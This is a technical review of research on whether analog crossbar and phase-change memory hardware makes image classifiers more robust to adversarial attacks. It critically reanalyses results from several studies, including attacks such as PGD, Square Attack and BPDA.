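Halving the lowest device resistance to 10 kilohms also reversed which attack was stronger. On the 32 × 32 crossbar at 8/255, the adversarial loss was 61.61 points under the uninformed attack and 69.72 under the informed one. The two researchers attribute the stronger informed attack to larger currents, and report that it changed the pixels about 7% more on average. But PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so larger currents alone cannot make its steps longer.

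This test provides the best evidence of a real effect. Clean accuracy must be at least 69.72%, so the crossbar still classified at least 8.1% of the images correctly under the uninformed attack. By the estimate above, software would classify no more than about 3% correctly. The crossbar therefore improved accuracy by about five points against an attacker who didn't know the hardware, and the informed attack removed at least that much. The Purdue group found the same pattern.

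### Attacks with a single step

The crossbars do better against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which amounts to a single PGD step of the full budget. The next table gives results for the noise-trained network on the 16 × 16 crossbar and states the change per pixel as a fraction of the brightness range. The estimates use the clean accuracies of 84.16% and 75.38% from the PGD results.

| Change per pixel | Loss: software / uninformed / informed | Estimated adversarial accuracy: software / uninformed / informed |
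|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.52 / 39.67 / 38.08 | 30.64 / 35.71 / 37.30 |
| 0.10 | 62.86 / 48.32 / 46.08 | 21.30 / 27.06 / 29.30 |
| 0.30 | 75.37 / 60.73 / 56.44 | 8.79 / 14.65 / 18.94 |

Against the uninformed attacker, the apparent gain is about 14 points throughout, but only five or six remain after the correction. Against the informed attacker, between seven and ten points remain. These gains may be real, but only against a weak attack that uses a single gradient. A change of 0.05 is almost 13/255, and PGD cut accuracy on this crossbar to about 3% with a change less than a sixth as large. An attacker who can compute one gradient can usually compute the several that PGD needs.

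### Larger crossbars and cheaper devices

Under the informed PGD attack at 2/255, the ordinary network's adversarial loss was 71.78 points on the 16 × 16 crossbar, 71.13 on the 32 × 32 and 67.92 on the 64 × 64. Bhattacharjee and Panda conclude that larger crossbars give more protection because they contain more unwanted resistance. But larger crossbars also reduce clean accuracy more, and an extra drop of four points between the smallest crossbar and the largest would account for the whole trend.

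The noise-trained network allows a more direct check for two of the sizes. Its estimated accuracy under the informed attack is 6.48% on the 16 × 16 crossbar and 6.31% on the 32 × 32, so the larger size brings no benefit. For the ordinary network on the 64 × 64 crossbar, the loss falls from 67.92 to 67.14 when the budget doubles from 2/255 to 4/255, so the larger attack left slightly more images correctly classified. A properly working attack shouldn't do that, apart from random variation.

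Increasing the random differences between devices from 5% to 15% added no robustness, and neither did raising the devices' highest resistance, even by a factor of 200. Any effect the errors had in this study came mainly from the resistance of the circuit.

### Comparison with quantization

QUANOS is a software method that stores some layers of a network with fewer bits than others. It measures how strongly each layer responds to an attack. If a is a layer's activation vector for a clean image and a_adv the vector for the attacked image, the layer's sensitivity is

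ANS = ‖a_adv − a‖ / ‖a‖

A layer with sensitivity s keeps 16 − round(16s) of its original 16 bits. A sensitivity of 0.7 leaves 5 bits, and 0.4 leaves 10. Panda applies the rule after about 30 passes through the training data, then trains the quantized network to completion.

Bhattacharjee and Panda compared QUANOS with a VGG16 on 32 × 32 crossbars, using CIFAR-100 and uninformed attacks. The crossbar network's adversarial loss was about 4 points lower than QUANOS's under FGSM, but 18 to 22 points higher under PGD.

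Lost clean accuracy could explain the crossbar's small lead over QUANOS. In Panda's CIFAR-100 test, on a different network, QUANOS lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points compared with 16-bit precision. The crossbar would have to lower it by about 8 points for its lead to disappear. Its estimated drop on CIFAR-10 was already 8.5 points, and Bhattacharjee and Panda found a larger drop on CIFAR-100. QUANOS's lead under PGD is harder to explain this way, because its clean accuracy would have to be about 20 points below the crossbar's.

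QUANOS is still unproven as a defence. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) cites evidence that quantization works through gradient masking, with limited effect, and criticizes QUANOS for ignoring the loss that quantization causes. At least one of Panda's figures must also be wrong. She lists an adversarial loss of 90 points on CIFAR-100 for a 4-bit network with adversarial training, which would require a clean accuracy of at least 90%. The same design without adversarial training reaches only 72.1%, and adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy.

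The pair also combined crossbars with images rounded to 4 or 2 bits. With this combination, the adversarial loss under FGSM stayed the same as the change per pixel rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Rounding made the crossbar more vulnerable at the smaller changes, and rounding to 4 bits made it less vulnerable only at 0.3.

### When adversarial loss is useful

Adversarial loss works well for comparing networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, as in QUANOS. On CIFAR-10, QUANOS had a clean accuracy of 90.7%, against 90.5% for a network with 5 bits in every layer, so a difference in their losses is almost exactly a difference in adversarial accuracy. Panda found that QUANOS's loss was about 10 points lower under FGSM and 15 points lower under PGD, and none of that reduction came from lower clean accuracy.

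Adversarial loss is also useful to someone who has accepted an analog chip's ordinary mistakes in return for lower energy use and wants to know how much extra harm an attacker can do. If one network's accuracy falls from 90% to 40% under attack and another's falls from 70% to 38%, the second has the smaller adversarial loss. But it makes more mistakes both with and without the attack, so a buyer choosing between them needs the separate accuracies.

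Later that year, in *SwitchX*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) themselves criticized adversarial loss, because a network with 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with or without an attack, has a loss of zero though it is only guessing. Instead, they plot the change in clean accuracy against the change in adversarial accuracy, both relative to software, and call a result favourable if adversarial accuracy rises by more than clean accuracy falls. On such a plot, the ordinary VGG8 under the uninformed PGD attack at 2/255 would sit at about −8.5 for clean accuracy and +0.4 for adversarial accuracy, far from the favourable region.

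SwitchX maps networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 onto crossbars, and swaps the two device states where this puts more devices in the high-resistance state. This reduces the current and therefore the error. On 32 × 32 crossbars with CIFAR-10, the method raised clean accuracy by about 10 points and accuracy under FGSM by 2 to 5 points compared with the usual mapping. With training designed to favour the high-resistance state, the gains reached about 35 points for clean accuracy and 6 to 16 points under FGSM. Smaller errors went with better accuracy under attack, and the 32 × 32 crossbars did worse than the 16 × 16 ones, which is the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

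Some SwitchX results suggest that the crossbars protect against uninformed attackers. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, the 16 × 16 crossbars gained more adversarial accuracy than they lost in clean accuracy. The informed attack was much more effective, as the pair now expected.

The older measure remained in use for a while. *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, 2021) repeated the VGG8 losses and concluded that running a network on hardware guarantees better robustness. In *XploreNAS* (2023), the same three researchers called hardware errors a serious threat to adversarial security and reported adversarial accuracy directly. They took a network that software-only methods had made robust, with 52–56% accuracy under PGD, and put it on simulated 64 × 64 crossbars. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to about 20% under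 two steps of PGD and 14% under twenty.

This network started out more robust than VGG8, so it had more to lose, and the simulated devices varied by 35% instead of 10%. Part of the fall may also come from mistakes the network would make without an attack, since the paper's table of clean accuracies omits it. But if crossbar errors protected networks in general, they should have offset some of that damage, and the network lost more than half of its accuracy under attack.

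## Networks trained against attacks or hardware noise

Adversarial training has held up better than the random defences of 2017 and 2018, so anyone who needs a robust analog chip would probably start with it and then want to know whether hardware errors add anything. Tao and colleagues tested this on two of the Purdue group's simulated crossbars, with non-ideality factors of 0.14 and 0.26. They used 10-layer ResNets for CIFAR-10 and 20-layer ResNets for CIFAR-100, each in a narrow version and one four times as wide. They trained each of these four designs once on ordinary images and once on PGD-attacked images at each of four attack budgets (2, 4, 6 and 8/255).

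### The cost in clean accuracy

On the 0.14 crossbar, the ordinary networks lost an average of 3.4 points of clean accuracy and the adversarially trained ones lost 6.2. On the 0.26 crossbar, the losses were 6.4 and 10.3 points. Tao and colleagues say the adversarially trained networks lost twice as much, although the ratios are closer to 1.8 and 1.6. A CIFAR-100 network trained at 4/255 lost the most, 20.12 points on the 0.26 crossbar.

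This may seem odd, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small disturbances. But it does so only for disturbances to the image, and hardware errors enter at every layer. To see where they did the damage, Tao and colleagues compared each layer's exact output Z_digital with its output on the crossbar, Z_analog, over 1,000 test images. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = log₁₀ Σ ( ‖Z_analog‖² / ‖Z_digital − Z_analog‖² )

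For a single image, an error of length 1 in an output of length 10 gives a ratio of 2, and an error of length 2 gives about 1.4. The adversarially trained networks had lower ratios in the later layers, which influence the answer most directly. In the 20-layer networks, the ratio was lower in every layer from the 11th on except the 18th.

Part of the explanation may lie in a quantity called the layer cushion. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix A, the cushion is the largest number μ for which

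μ ‖A‖_F ‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖

holds for every input in the sample. Here ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The cushion is high if the layer amplifies its real inputs about as strongly as it amplifies random noise, or more strongly.

Suppose a layer multiplies the first component of its input by 3 and the second by 1, so that ‖A‖_F = √10 ≈ 3.16. The input (1, 0) produces an output of length 3, which gives a ratio of 3/3.16 = 0.95. The input (0, 1) produces an output of length 1, which gives 1/3.16 = 0.32. If both inputs occur, the cushion is the smaller ratio, 0.32. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each component of the input. The resulting noise in the output has a typical length of 0.32 in both cases, which is 11% of the first output's length and 32% of the second's.

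In the CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training lowered the cushion of the later layers, so errors from earlier layers grew relative to the signal. A ReLU shortens a vector by setting its negative entries to zero, so (3, −4), of length 5, becomes (3, 0), of length 3. This shortening was also weaker after adversarial training.

These measurements are consistent with the loss of accuracy but don't fully explain it. A related cushion, computed across the last two convolutional layers of a CIFAR-100 network, averaged 0.1325 after ordinary training and 0.1304 after adversarial training. Sensitivity to noise grows with the inverse square of the cushion, so this difference raises it by only about 3%. The theory also assumes random noise unrelated to the signal, whereas the simulated crossbars make the same error every time they receive the same input.

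### Attacks within and beyond the training budget

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the narrow CIFAR-10 network after adversarial training at two budgets. PGD ran for 50 steps and Square Attack had 1,000 queries per image. Both attacks assumed exact digital hardware.

| Attack | Trained at 2/255: digital | 0.14 | 0.26 | Trained at 6/255: digital | 0.14 | 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
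| None | 84.55 | 80.45 | 75.98 | 75.22 | 70.91 | 69.27 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 69.42 | 69.04 | 66.26 | 67.25 | 64.84 | 62.88 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 16.20 | 24.12 | 27.79 | 37.69 | 41.31 | 42.20 |
| Square Attack, 4/255 | 72.62 | 74.01 | 70.29 | 67.49 | 67.35 | 65.82 |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 57.14 | 67.26 | 63.75 | 58.77 | 63.40 | 62.09 |

Under PGD, the crossbars generally helped only when the attack budget was larger than the training budget. Against attacks at 8/255, the network trained at 2/255 gained 7.92 points of accuracy on one crossbar and 11.59 on the other. Against attacks at 2/255, both networks lost accuracy on both crossbars. One exception was the CIFAR-100 network trained at 6/255, which lost 0.15 and 1.91 points on the two crossbars under PGD at 8/255.

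Tao and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. Hardware errors cause some mistakes, but they also make some attacks fail because the attacker's gradients don't match the hardware's. When attacks are no stronger than those used in training, the network already handles most attacked images correctly, so the gradient mismatch can prevent few failures. Stronger attacks succeed much more often on the digital network, and some of these fail on the crossbar.

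The crossbar compares less favourably when clean accuracy is matched. The network trained at 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 75.98% on the 0.26 crossbar, almost the same as the 75.22% of the digital network trained at 6/255. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy is 27.79% for the crossbar network and 37.69% for the digital one. If a loss of about nine points of clean accuracy is acceptable, training against larger perturbations therefore improves robustness more than the crossbar does. The attack on the digital network was also stronger, because it used the correct gradients and the attack on the crossbar did not.

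Tao and colleagues point out that training at a smaller attack budget can give better results on a crossbar, both with and without an attack. For example, at an attack budget of 2/255 on the 0.14 crossbar, the narrow CIFAR-100 network has 41.85% accuracy if trained at 2/255 but only 34.13% if trained at 6/255. This is useful advice for someone who has already chosen the crossbar. But the digital versions of these networks reach 42.52% and 41.39%, so the crossbar lowered accuracy by 0.67 percentage points in the first and 7.26 in the second.

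Accuracy gains were again largest under Square Attack, up to 20 to 30 points at a budget of 16/255, but they are again weak evidence of robustness. At 8/255, an ordinary network kept 0.32% accuracy on digital hardware and 46.27% on the 0.14 crossbar. PGD with the same budget reduced that network's accuracy on the crossbar to about zero. It therefore found adversarial examples within the budget for nearly all the images that survived Square Attack, without any knowledge of the crossbar.

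Tao and colleagues did not test an informed attacker. In the earlier Purdue study of ordinary networks, an attacker who ran the forward pass on the simulated crossbar removed 74% to 96% of the gain under PGD. The same reduction here would shrink the best gain in the table from 11.59 points to between 0.5 and 3, while the loss of 8.57 points on clean images would remain.

### Random noise of the same size

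Tao and colleagues tested whether ordinary random noise would work as well as the crossbar. They measured how far each layer's output on the crossbar differed from the exact result, then ran the networks digitally, adding Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation after each layer. The networks were adversarially trained at 2/255, and the PGD attacker didn't know about the noise.

Tao and colleagues found that noise matched to the 0.14 crossbar raised adversarial accuracy by at most 3.65 points, and noise matched to the 0.26 crossbar raised it by at most 4.78. Matching the average error as well made almost no difference, with gains of 3.53 and 4.85 points. The crossbars themselves had produced gains roughly twice as large. The researchers conclude that crossbar errors have a property that helps against attacks and that arbitrary noise lacks.

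The difference between the crossbar and random noise may be real, but gradient mismatch can account for it. Fresh noise that averages zero pushes an attacked image back towards the right class about as often as it pushes it further away. The crossbar changes the function in the same way every time, so the gradients of an attacker who doesn't know the crossbar can be consistently wrong. An attacker who knows it would not have that problem. To test whether the network is robust or the attacker just lacks information, the comparison would need an attacker who knows the crossbar in one case and the noise distribution in the other.

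### Training with hardware errors

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks. Two groups have tested whether hardware-aware training, which prepares a network for the chip's errors, also helps against attacks.

Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2025), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, found that this training significantly improved robustness even when the designer had limited knowledge of the hardware's errors. They simulated a very small network (784 inputs, 32 hidden units and 10 outputs) on crossbars with 10% or 20% of the devices stuck in the off state, and included cases where the training assumed the wrong errors. The attacker used FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and assumed ideal hardware.

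The networks benefited even when the errors used in training differed from those they later met, so the training probably did more than fit them to one kind of fault. Joksas and colleagues speculate that the errors act as regularization, which discourages a network from learning an overly complicated function. They show the size of the gains only in graphs. The attack they tested, a single step by an uninformed attacker, is about the weakest white-box test there is, so the study doesn't establish how much of the gains would survive PGD.

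Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*, used larger networks and errors measured on three prototype chips with resistive memory. Each column of these chips adds 64 products, each +1 or −1, so the exact sum lies between −64 and +64. A 3-bit converter converts the sum to one of eight levels, from −17 to 14. Because of noise, a true sum of 10 might come out as 8 on most runs and as 4 or 14 on others.

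The group made 128,000 measurements with random inputs and recorded in a table how often each true sum produced each level. The chips were too small to hold a whole network, so the group simulated one, drawing a random level from the table for every sum. The simulation therefore treats all the measured error as noise drawn independently for each sum, even error that would repeat on the chip, such as a particular column always reading slightly high for a certain input.

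Noise-aware training recovered much of the accuracy lost to this noise. The figures are clean accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over the three chips.

| Precision of weights and activations | Exact software | Chip noise, ordinary training | Chip noise, noise-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 89.24 | 82.10 | 87.22 |
| 2 bits | 90.24 | 81.14 | 87.55 |
| 4 bits | 92.81 | 79.39 | 90.88 |

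Without noise training, the networks with more bits lost the most accuracy, because the chip handles one bit at a time and the noise from each pass adds up. Training with measured noise brought the 4-bit network to 90.9%, compared with about 87% for two earlier methods that add Gaussian noise to the weights, though the test used the same measured noise as the training, which favours the group's own method. A single network trained on the noise of all three chips did at least as well as networks trained for each chip separately, reaching 91.22% at 4 bits.

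Cherupally and colleagues attacked the network by training a full-precision substitute to imitate it and running PGD on the substitute. They avoided a direct white-box attack because rounding masks the gradients. Noise in both training and inference improved adversarial accuracy by up to about 6 points over a conventionally trained network, and including adversarial training raised the improvement to as much as 25 points.

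The cause of the 6-point gain is unclear because the training and the hardware changed together. If the conventional network also ran with chip noise, it started 5 to 11 points behind on clean images, which could account for the whole gain. The 25-point difference is even weaker evidence about hardware noise, because adversarial training alone greatly raises robustness.

An attack that accounted for the noise would have been possible, because Cherupally and colleagues trained through the noisy converter in the same way that BPDA attacks a network, with the measured noise in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass. *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to noise models that software cannot practically differentiate, and improves accuracy by up to 5.3% over standard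 noise-aware training. Anyone who can train a network through a model of the chip can also use that model to attack it, averaging the gradients over many draws of the noise.

### Noise as a penalty on steep functions

Noise added during training can make a network more robust, even if no noise is present afterwards. The classic argument is in Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Bishop considers a network with outputs y_k(x) that is trained to minimize E, half its average squared error. During training, he adds a small random disturbance to each input. The disturbances are independent and have mean zero and variance η².

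To first order, a disturbance ξ_i changes an output by ξ_i times the slope ∂y_k/∂x_i. When Bishop averages the squared error over the noise, the terms with a single ξ_i vanish, since positive and negative disturbances cancel. The squared slopes remain, together with a term that multiplies the curvature of y_k by the difference between the output and its target. Near the best solution, each output is close to the average target for that input, so these differences cancel on average and the curvature term becomes negligible. Training with noise therefore amounts to minimizing

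E + η²/2 × Σ_k Σ_i average of (∂y_k/∂x_i)²

without noise. The extra term penalizes steep functions, and steepness is also what an attacker exploits.

A model with two inputs shows how training with noise can help. Suppose both inputs always equal x and the target is also x. The output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is then correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) fit the data equally well, but an attacker who can change each input by ε can move the output by 5ε with the first pair and only ε with the second. The sum of squared slopes is 13 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so training with a little noise leads to weights very close to (0.5, 0.5). The resulting model is harder to fool, even when it runs on an exact digital processor.

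According to Bishop, a designer can reach the same solution by adding the penalty directly or by correcting the weights after ordinary training. This kind of robustness therefore doesn't require noisy hardware, though training a network to tolerate a chip's noise might still produce it as a by-product.

Hardware noise enters the network at a different point from Bishop's noise, which can remove the benefit. If the weights in the two-input model each have a random error of variance τ² and the inputs are left undisturbed, the average squared error rises by τ²(x₁² + x₂²) whatever the weights are, so the noise does not make training favor (0.5, 0.5) over (3, −2). In a network with more layers, noise after the first layer does penalize steepness in later layers, but larger outputs from the first layer can avoid the penalty, a loophole that PixelDP also had to close.

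*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) extends the analysis to Gaussian noise throughout a network. Such noise penalizes functions that vary rapidly, acts most strongly on the layers near the output, and widens the margins between classes. Wider margins should help most against attacks that stop just past the decision boundary.

Actual gains are less certain than the theory suggests. By the estimates given earlier, the network trained with noise on its activations in the Yale simulations did no better under PGD in software than the ordinary one. A clear test of how much noise helps during training and during use would attack networks trained with and without noise, each run with and without it. The same question applies to the experiment on IBM's phase-change chip, since its network had also been through hardware-aware training.

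### When the noise changes after training

A chip's noise varies with temperature and age, so a network rarely runs at exactly the noise level it was trained at. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) measured how this mismatch affects accuracy. They added Gaussian noise between the layers of several image classifiers, trained each network at one noise level and tested it at levels from 0.1 to 3.0. Noise-trained networks did better than networks hardened by rounding to 4 bits, a ranking that *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) also supports. But the noise-trained networks did best near their training level. For example, a small network trained at 1.0 lost accuracy as the noise moved away from that level.

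Wang and colleagues score a network by dividing its average accuracy over the whole range of noise levels by the average accuracy of a set of networks each trained for one level. If the network averages 60% and the set averages 80%, the network scores 75%. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.5 scored 58.6%, and one trained at 0.1 scored 37.9%.

Their remedy is to vary the noise during training. For each image, they draw a noise level from a bell curve centred on 0.45 times the expected level, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 times that level. Most images get less noise than the chip is expected to produce, and about one in twelve gets more. This raised the score of the network trained at 0.5 from 58.6% to 86.5%, with no loss of accuracy at the expected level. Wang and colleagues report overall improvements from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on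 Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. The method helped little when the expected noise was low, raising the score from 37.9% to 43.2% at 0.1.

These tests show that clean accuracy is sensitive to the noise level, but none of them involved an attacker, so they don't show whether adversarial robustness is equally sensitive. Even so, the adversarial accuracy of a noise-trained network measured on a new chip may not hold after a year of drift, because by then the network may be misclassifying more images without any attack.

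Moving a network from its own chip to exact digital hardware also changes the noise level, from the training level to zero. A network trained for strong noise may be less accurate without it. If the network classifies more attacked images correctly on the chip than on the digital processor, part of the difference may come from accuracy on clean images that it lost in the move, not from protection by the noise.

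## An experiment on IBM's phase-change memory chip

Lammie and colleagues, at IBM Research in Switzerland, ran attacked images through a physical chip and describe their work as the first experimental validation of its robustness. The Purdue and Yale studies had simulated their crossbars, while Cherupally and colleagues had measured real chips but simulated the network. Lammie and colleagues released a preprint in November 2024 and published the study in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. Fewer attacks succeeded on the chip than on a digital version of the same network, even when the attacker could take measurements inside the chip. But that attacker apparently made only one noisy run per step. In simulations, errors that never change protected the network as well as noise that changes on every run, which casts doubt on the idea that randomness is the cause.

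### One network on five targets

The experiment used IBM's 64-core phase-change memory chip from 2023. Each core is a crossbar of 256 × 256 cells, so the chip can store 4,194,304 weights. Each cell stores one weight in four devices, two for the positive part and two for the negative part. The network was ResNet9s, a small classifier for CIFAR-10 images. The chip did the matrix multiplications, and software did the rest.

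After normal training, Lammie and colleagues retrained the network with random errors on its weights, with a standard deviation of 0.08. They then attacked five versions of it:

| Target | Weights | Clean accuracy | Where they computed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, exact software | Ordinary training | 88.42% | On the target |
| Retrained network, exact software | Hardware-aware training | 87.80% | On the target |
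| Simulated digital accelerator | Retrained weights, rounded to 4 bits | 86.56% | On the target |
| Simulated analog chip | Retrained weights with simulated errors | 84.85% | On the target |
| Physical analog chip | Retrained weights as programmed | 84.31% | On the simulated chip |

Hardware-aware training can itself make a network more robust. The second row controls for this, since the difference between the first two rows comes from training and any further difference on the chip comes from the hardware. The table has no row for the original network on the chip, so the study can't show whether hardware errors protect a network that wasn't trained for them.

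The three attacks were PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only one or a few pixels. Square Attack and OnePixel use the network's output scores and no gradients. Lammie and colleagues chose these two partly because gradient masking doesn't affect them, although noise does disturb both.

### Success rates along a diagonal

For each attack, the researchers varied the number of steps and the size of the permitted change, which gave a grid of success rates for every target. To show all the targets in one graph, they plotted the success rates along a diagonal line across each grid, from few steps and a small change to many steps and a large change.

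The line leaves out attacks that combine a small change with many steps, which matter for a noisy chip. Suppose that noise gives the attacker the right sign for a pixel 63% of the time, as in an earlier example, and that each PGD step is half the budget. After two steps, the pixel has moved an average of 26% of the permitted distance in the harmful direction. After many steps, the average settles at about 48%. On an exact network with a constant gradient, two steps cover the whole distance. The attack at the lower end of the line may therefore be finished on a digital network but unfinished on the chip.

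Lammie and colleagues set the upper end of each range by looking at altered images and stopping before the correct answer changed. That is a sensible way to limit the size of the change, but the number of PGD steps doesn't need such a limit, because the budget restricts the change however long the attack runs.

The chip's lower accuracy on clean images can also lower the attack's success rate. Out of 1,000 images, the original network classifies 884 correctly and the chip 843. In the worst case, the attack would have fooled the original network on all 41 images that the chip loses. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time on the original network would then succeed 5.6% of the time on the chip, even if the chip gave no protection. A 50% success rate would fall only to 47.6%, and an 85% rate only to 84.3%. Lost accuracy could therefore explain much of the chip's advantage against weak attacks,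 but not a large gap under strong ones.

The preprint gives numerical success rates only for an exact software network, measured during training, and shows all the comparisons between targets as curves. At the end of training, PGD with two steps and a magnitude setting of 2 fooled the network on 85.34% of the images it had classified correctly. OnePixel, with three pixels and four steps, fooled it on 64.81%. Clean accuracy was 88.39%, so adversarial accuracy was about 13% under PGD and 31% under OnePixel.

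Those curves have the same order under all three attacks. Hardware-aware training lowered the attack success rate, rounding to 4 bits lowered it further, and the physical chip had the lowest rate. The simulated chip's results agreed well with the physical chip's. Each gain in robustness came with a drop in clean accuracy.

It is odd that rounding helped the digital accelerator. The accelerator is deterministic and its weights are fixed, so an attacker who knows them should do about as well as before. But rounding may have masked the gradients, as it did in earlier software defences. The analog chip also rounds its inputs and outputs to 8 bits, but this explains little of its lead. When Lammie and colleagues simulated the chip with only its deterministic errors, the simulated chip was barely more robust than exact software.

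A larger doubt is whether the experiment used the strongest attack. Lammie and colleagues consider an attack strongest when it is computed and tested on the same target. This is often untrue for noisy or distorted networks, as the attacks on the Yale crossbars and on stochastic activation pruning showed. The obvious missing test is to compute attacks on the retrained network in exact software, where no noise disturbs the gradients, and run those images on the chip. If they succeeded more often than images computed on the simulated chip, part of the measured robustness would be due to noise in computing the attacks.

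### Noise on the outputs and noise on the weights

To find what caused the robustness, Lammie and colleagues changed the simulated chip so that it had only one source of random error at a time. They tested fixed and fresh errors on the weights and on the crossbar outputs. Because these four sources have different units and effects, the researchers made them comparable by adjusting the size of each until it reduced average clean accuracy by 5 points from the original network's. An automatic search made 100 attempts to find each size.

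When both reduced clean accuracy by this same amount, output noise protected the network more than weight noise did under all three attacks. The complete chip, whether physical or simulated, gave a level of protection between the two. It lost 3.57 points of clean accuracy in simulation and 4.11 on the hardware, slightly less than the single-source versions. In a further simulation with PGD, the researchers mixed output and weight noise in different proportions, keeping the loss of clean accuracy at about 5 points. The attack became more successful roughly in proportion to the share of weight noise.

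They attribute the difference to the noise's type, by which they mean whether its size depends on the input. They conclude that type and magnitude matter most and that location has a negligible effect.

The experiment can't support that conclusion by itself, because it changes the type and location of the noise together. All the noise on the weights depends on the input, and none of the noise on the outputs does. Testing a fifth source, output noise that grows with the length of the layer's input, would separate the two effects. If this noise protected the network as little as weight noise does, input dependence would be the cause of the difference. If it protected the network as well as ordinary output noise does, the cause would be location.

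In a fully connected layer, fresh weight noise has exactly the same effect as output noise proportional to the length of the input, so no experiment is needed to show that Lammie and colleagues are right about this case. But most layers of an image classifier are convolutional and use the same weights at every position in the image. An error in one of these weights disturbs many outputs in a related way, which could matter as much as the size of the noise.

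Training could also be part of the explanation. The retraining injected noise into the weights, and a network trained to tolerate weight noise may gain less protection from it. Dhillon and colleagues suspected the same of dropout. Output noise also allows a robustness certificate, but the certificate is too small to explain resistance to attacks of the usual size.

### Fixed errors did as well as fresh noise

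Under PGD, fixed errors and fresh noise gave the same robustness. They also reduced accuracy by 5 points at almost the same standard deviation. For weight errors, this was 0.123 when fixed and 0.125 when fresh, and for output errors it was 0.389 when fixed and 0.410 when fresh. Over 1,000 repetitions, accuracy varied more with fixed errors, as expected, because a chip with unusually harmful errors keeps them for every image.

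If the attacks had failed because the chip was unpredictable from one run to the next, fresh noise should have worked better. A chip with only fixed errors is deterministic. Fixed output errors, for instance, add a constant to each output, which is the same as slightly changing the network's biases. An attacker with the gradients of that network should be able to fool it about as easily as any other.

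The result makes sense if the fixed errors changed between making the attack and testing it. In the earlier example of an image just past the decision boundary, the attack fails 42% of the time on average, whether each chip's error is fixed or redrawn for every run. But an attacker who works on the chip that will classify the image can keep changing the image until it crosses that chip's boundary, so the fixed error gives no protection.

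Lammie and colleagues write that the simulation draws fixed errors only once, when it programs the weights, and that they repeated the evaluation ten times. They do not state whether each repetition programmed a new simulated chip, or whether the attack was computed on the same chip it was tested on. If the errors were redrawn, this part of the study measured how well attacks transfer between chips. If the errors stayed the same, the protection must come from something other than the attacker not knowing them, such as misleading gradients or a real change in the network, but the researchers do not say which.

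The physical chip's fixed errors certainly differed from those of the simulation that produced the attack images, so the main comparison uses a transfer attack. The attacker knew the retrained weights and the statistics of the errors, but not that chip's specific errors.

This distinction is unclear in the preprint's conclusions because the word "stochastic" covers any error that begins with a random draw, even one that then stays the same for months. The difference matters because an attacker needs to measure fixed errors only once. If fixed and changing errors gave equal protection, that would suggest an attacker who measures the chip can remove a good part of the defence.

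### An attack through the chip

Lammie and colleagues then built such an attack, which combines a fitted model of the chip with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It uses more information than any other attack on analog hardware described so far.

The attacker first estimates the weights that the chip actually holds. For each crossbar, the researchers sent in 2,000 random input vectors x_b, recorded the outputs ỹ_b and looked for the matrix Ĝ that best explains them:

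Ĝ = the matrix that minimizes Σ_b ‖Ĝ x_b − ỹ_b‖

Then the attack repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current image on the chip, and record the input to every layer and the final scores.
2. Build a copy of the network in software (the "proxy graph") and insert the recorded layer inputs, the recorded scores and the estimated weights.
3. Compute the gradient through this copy with exact arithmetic, replacing rounding with a smooth substitute.
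4. Change the image accordingly and start again.

OnePixel needs only the scores and skips the gradients.

A rough calculation shows how good the estimated weights are. Each column has 256 weights to estimate from 2,000 noisy outputs. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and ordinary least squares does the fitting, the error in each weight is about 1/√(2,000 − 256), or 1/42, of the noise in one output. The errors of 256 weights add up to about 0.4 times that noise when the attacker uses them to predict an output. With 20,000 measurements, this would drop to about 0.1. (The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from one measurement to the next. Slow noise and drift make the estimate worse, and the researchers suggest repeating it as the chip ages.)

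The attack was slow because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the images could not pass through the chip in the usual pipeline. The researchers therefore used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. About 843 of these were classified correctly, so an attack success rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 3.4 percentage points.

Images made with the chip fooled it more often than images made with the simulation, so knowing the chip's actual errors helped the attacker. However, PGD and OnePixel both succeeded less often on the chip than on the 4-bit digital accelerator, where the attacker faced no noise. Lammie and colleagues conclude that the chip has some inherent robustness even against an attacker with full access.

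The preprint does not describe averaging gradients over repeated runs, the method known as expectation over transformation. The attack computes each step from the layer inputs of a single run, which include that run's noise. Fresh noise helps most against this kind of attack. The gap between the chip and the digital accelerator is therefore an upper limit on the extra robustness that would remain against an attacker who averaged gradients, and nobody has measured how much the gap would shrink.

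Averaging gradients over repeated runs would have added less time than one might expect from how slow the attack was. Each step of the attack has to wait for the previous one, but repeated runs of the same image are independent and can share the pipeline. If the network takes nine pipeline stages, one run lasts nine stage times and ten runs last 18, so collecting ten times as many gradients would only double the time spent on inference.

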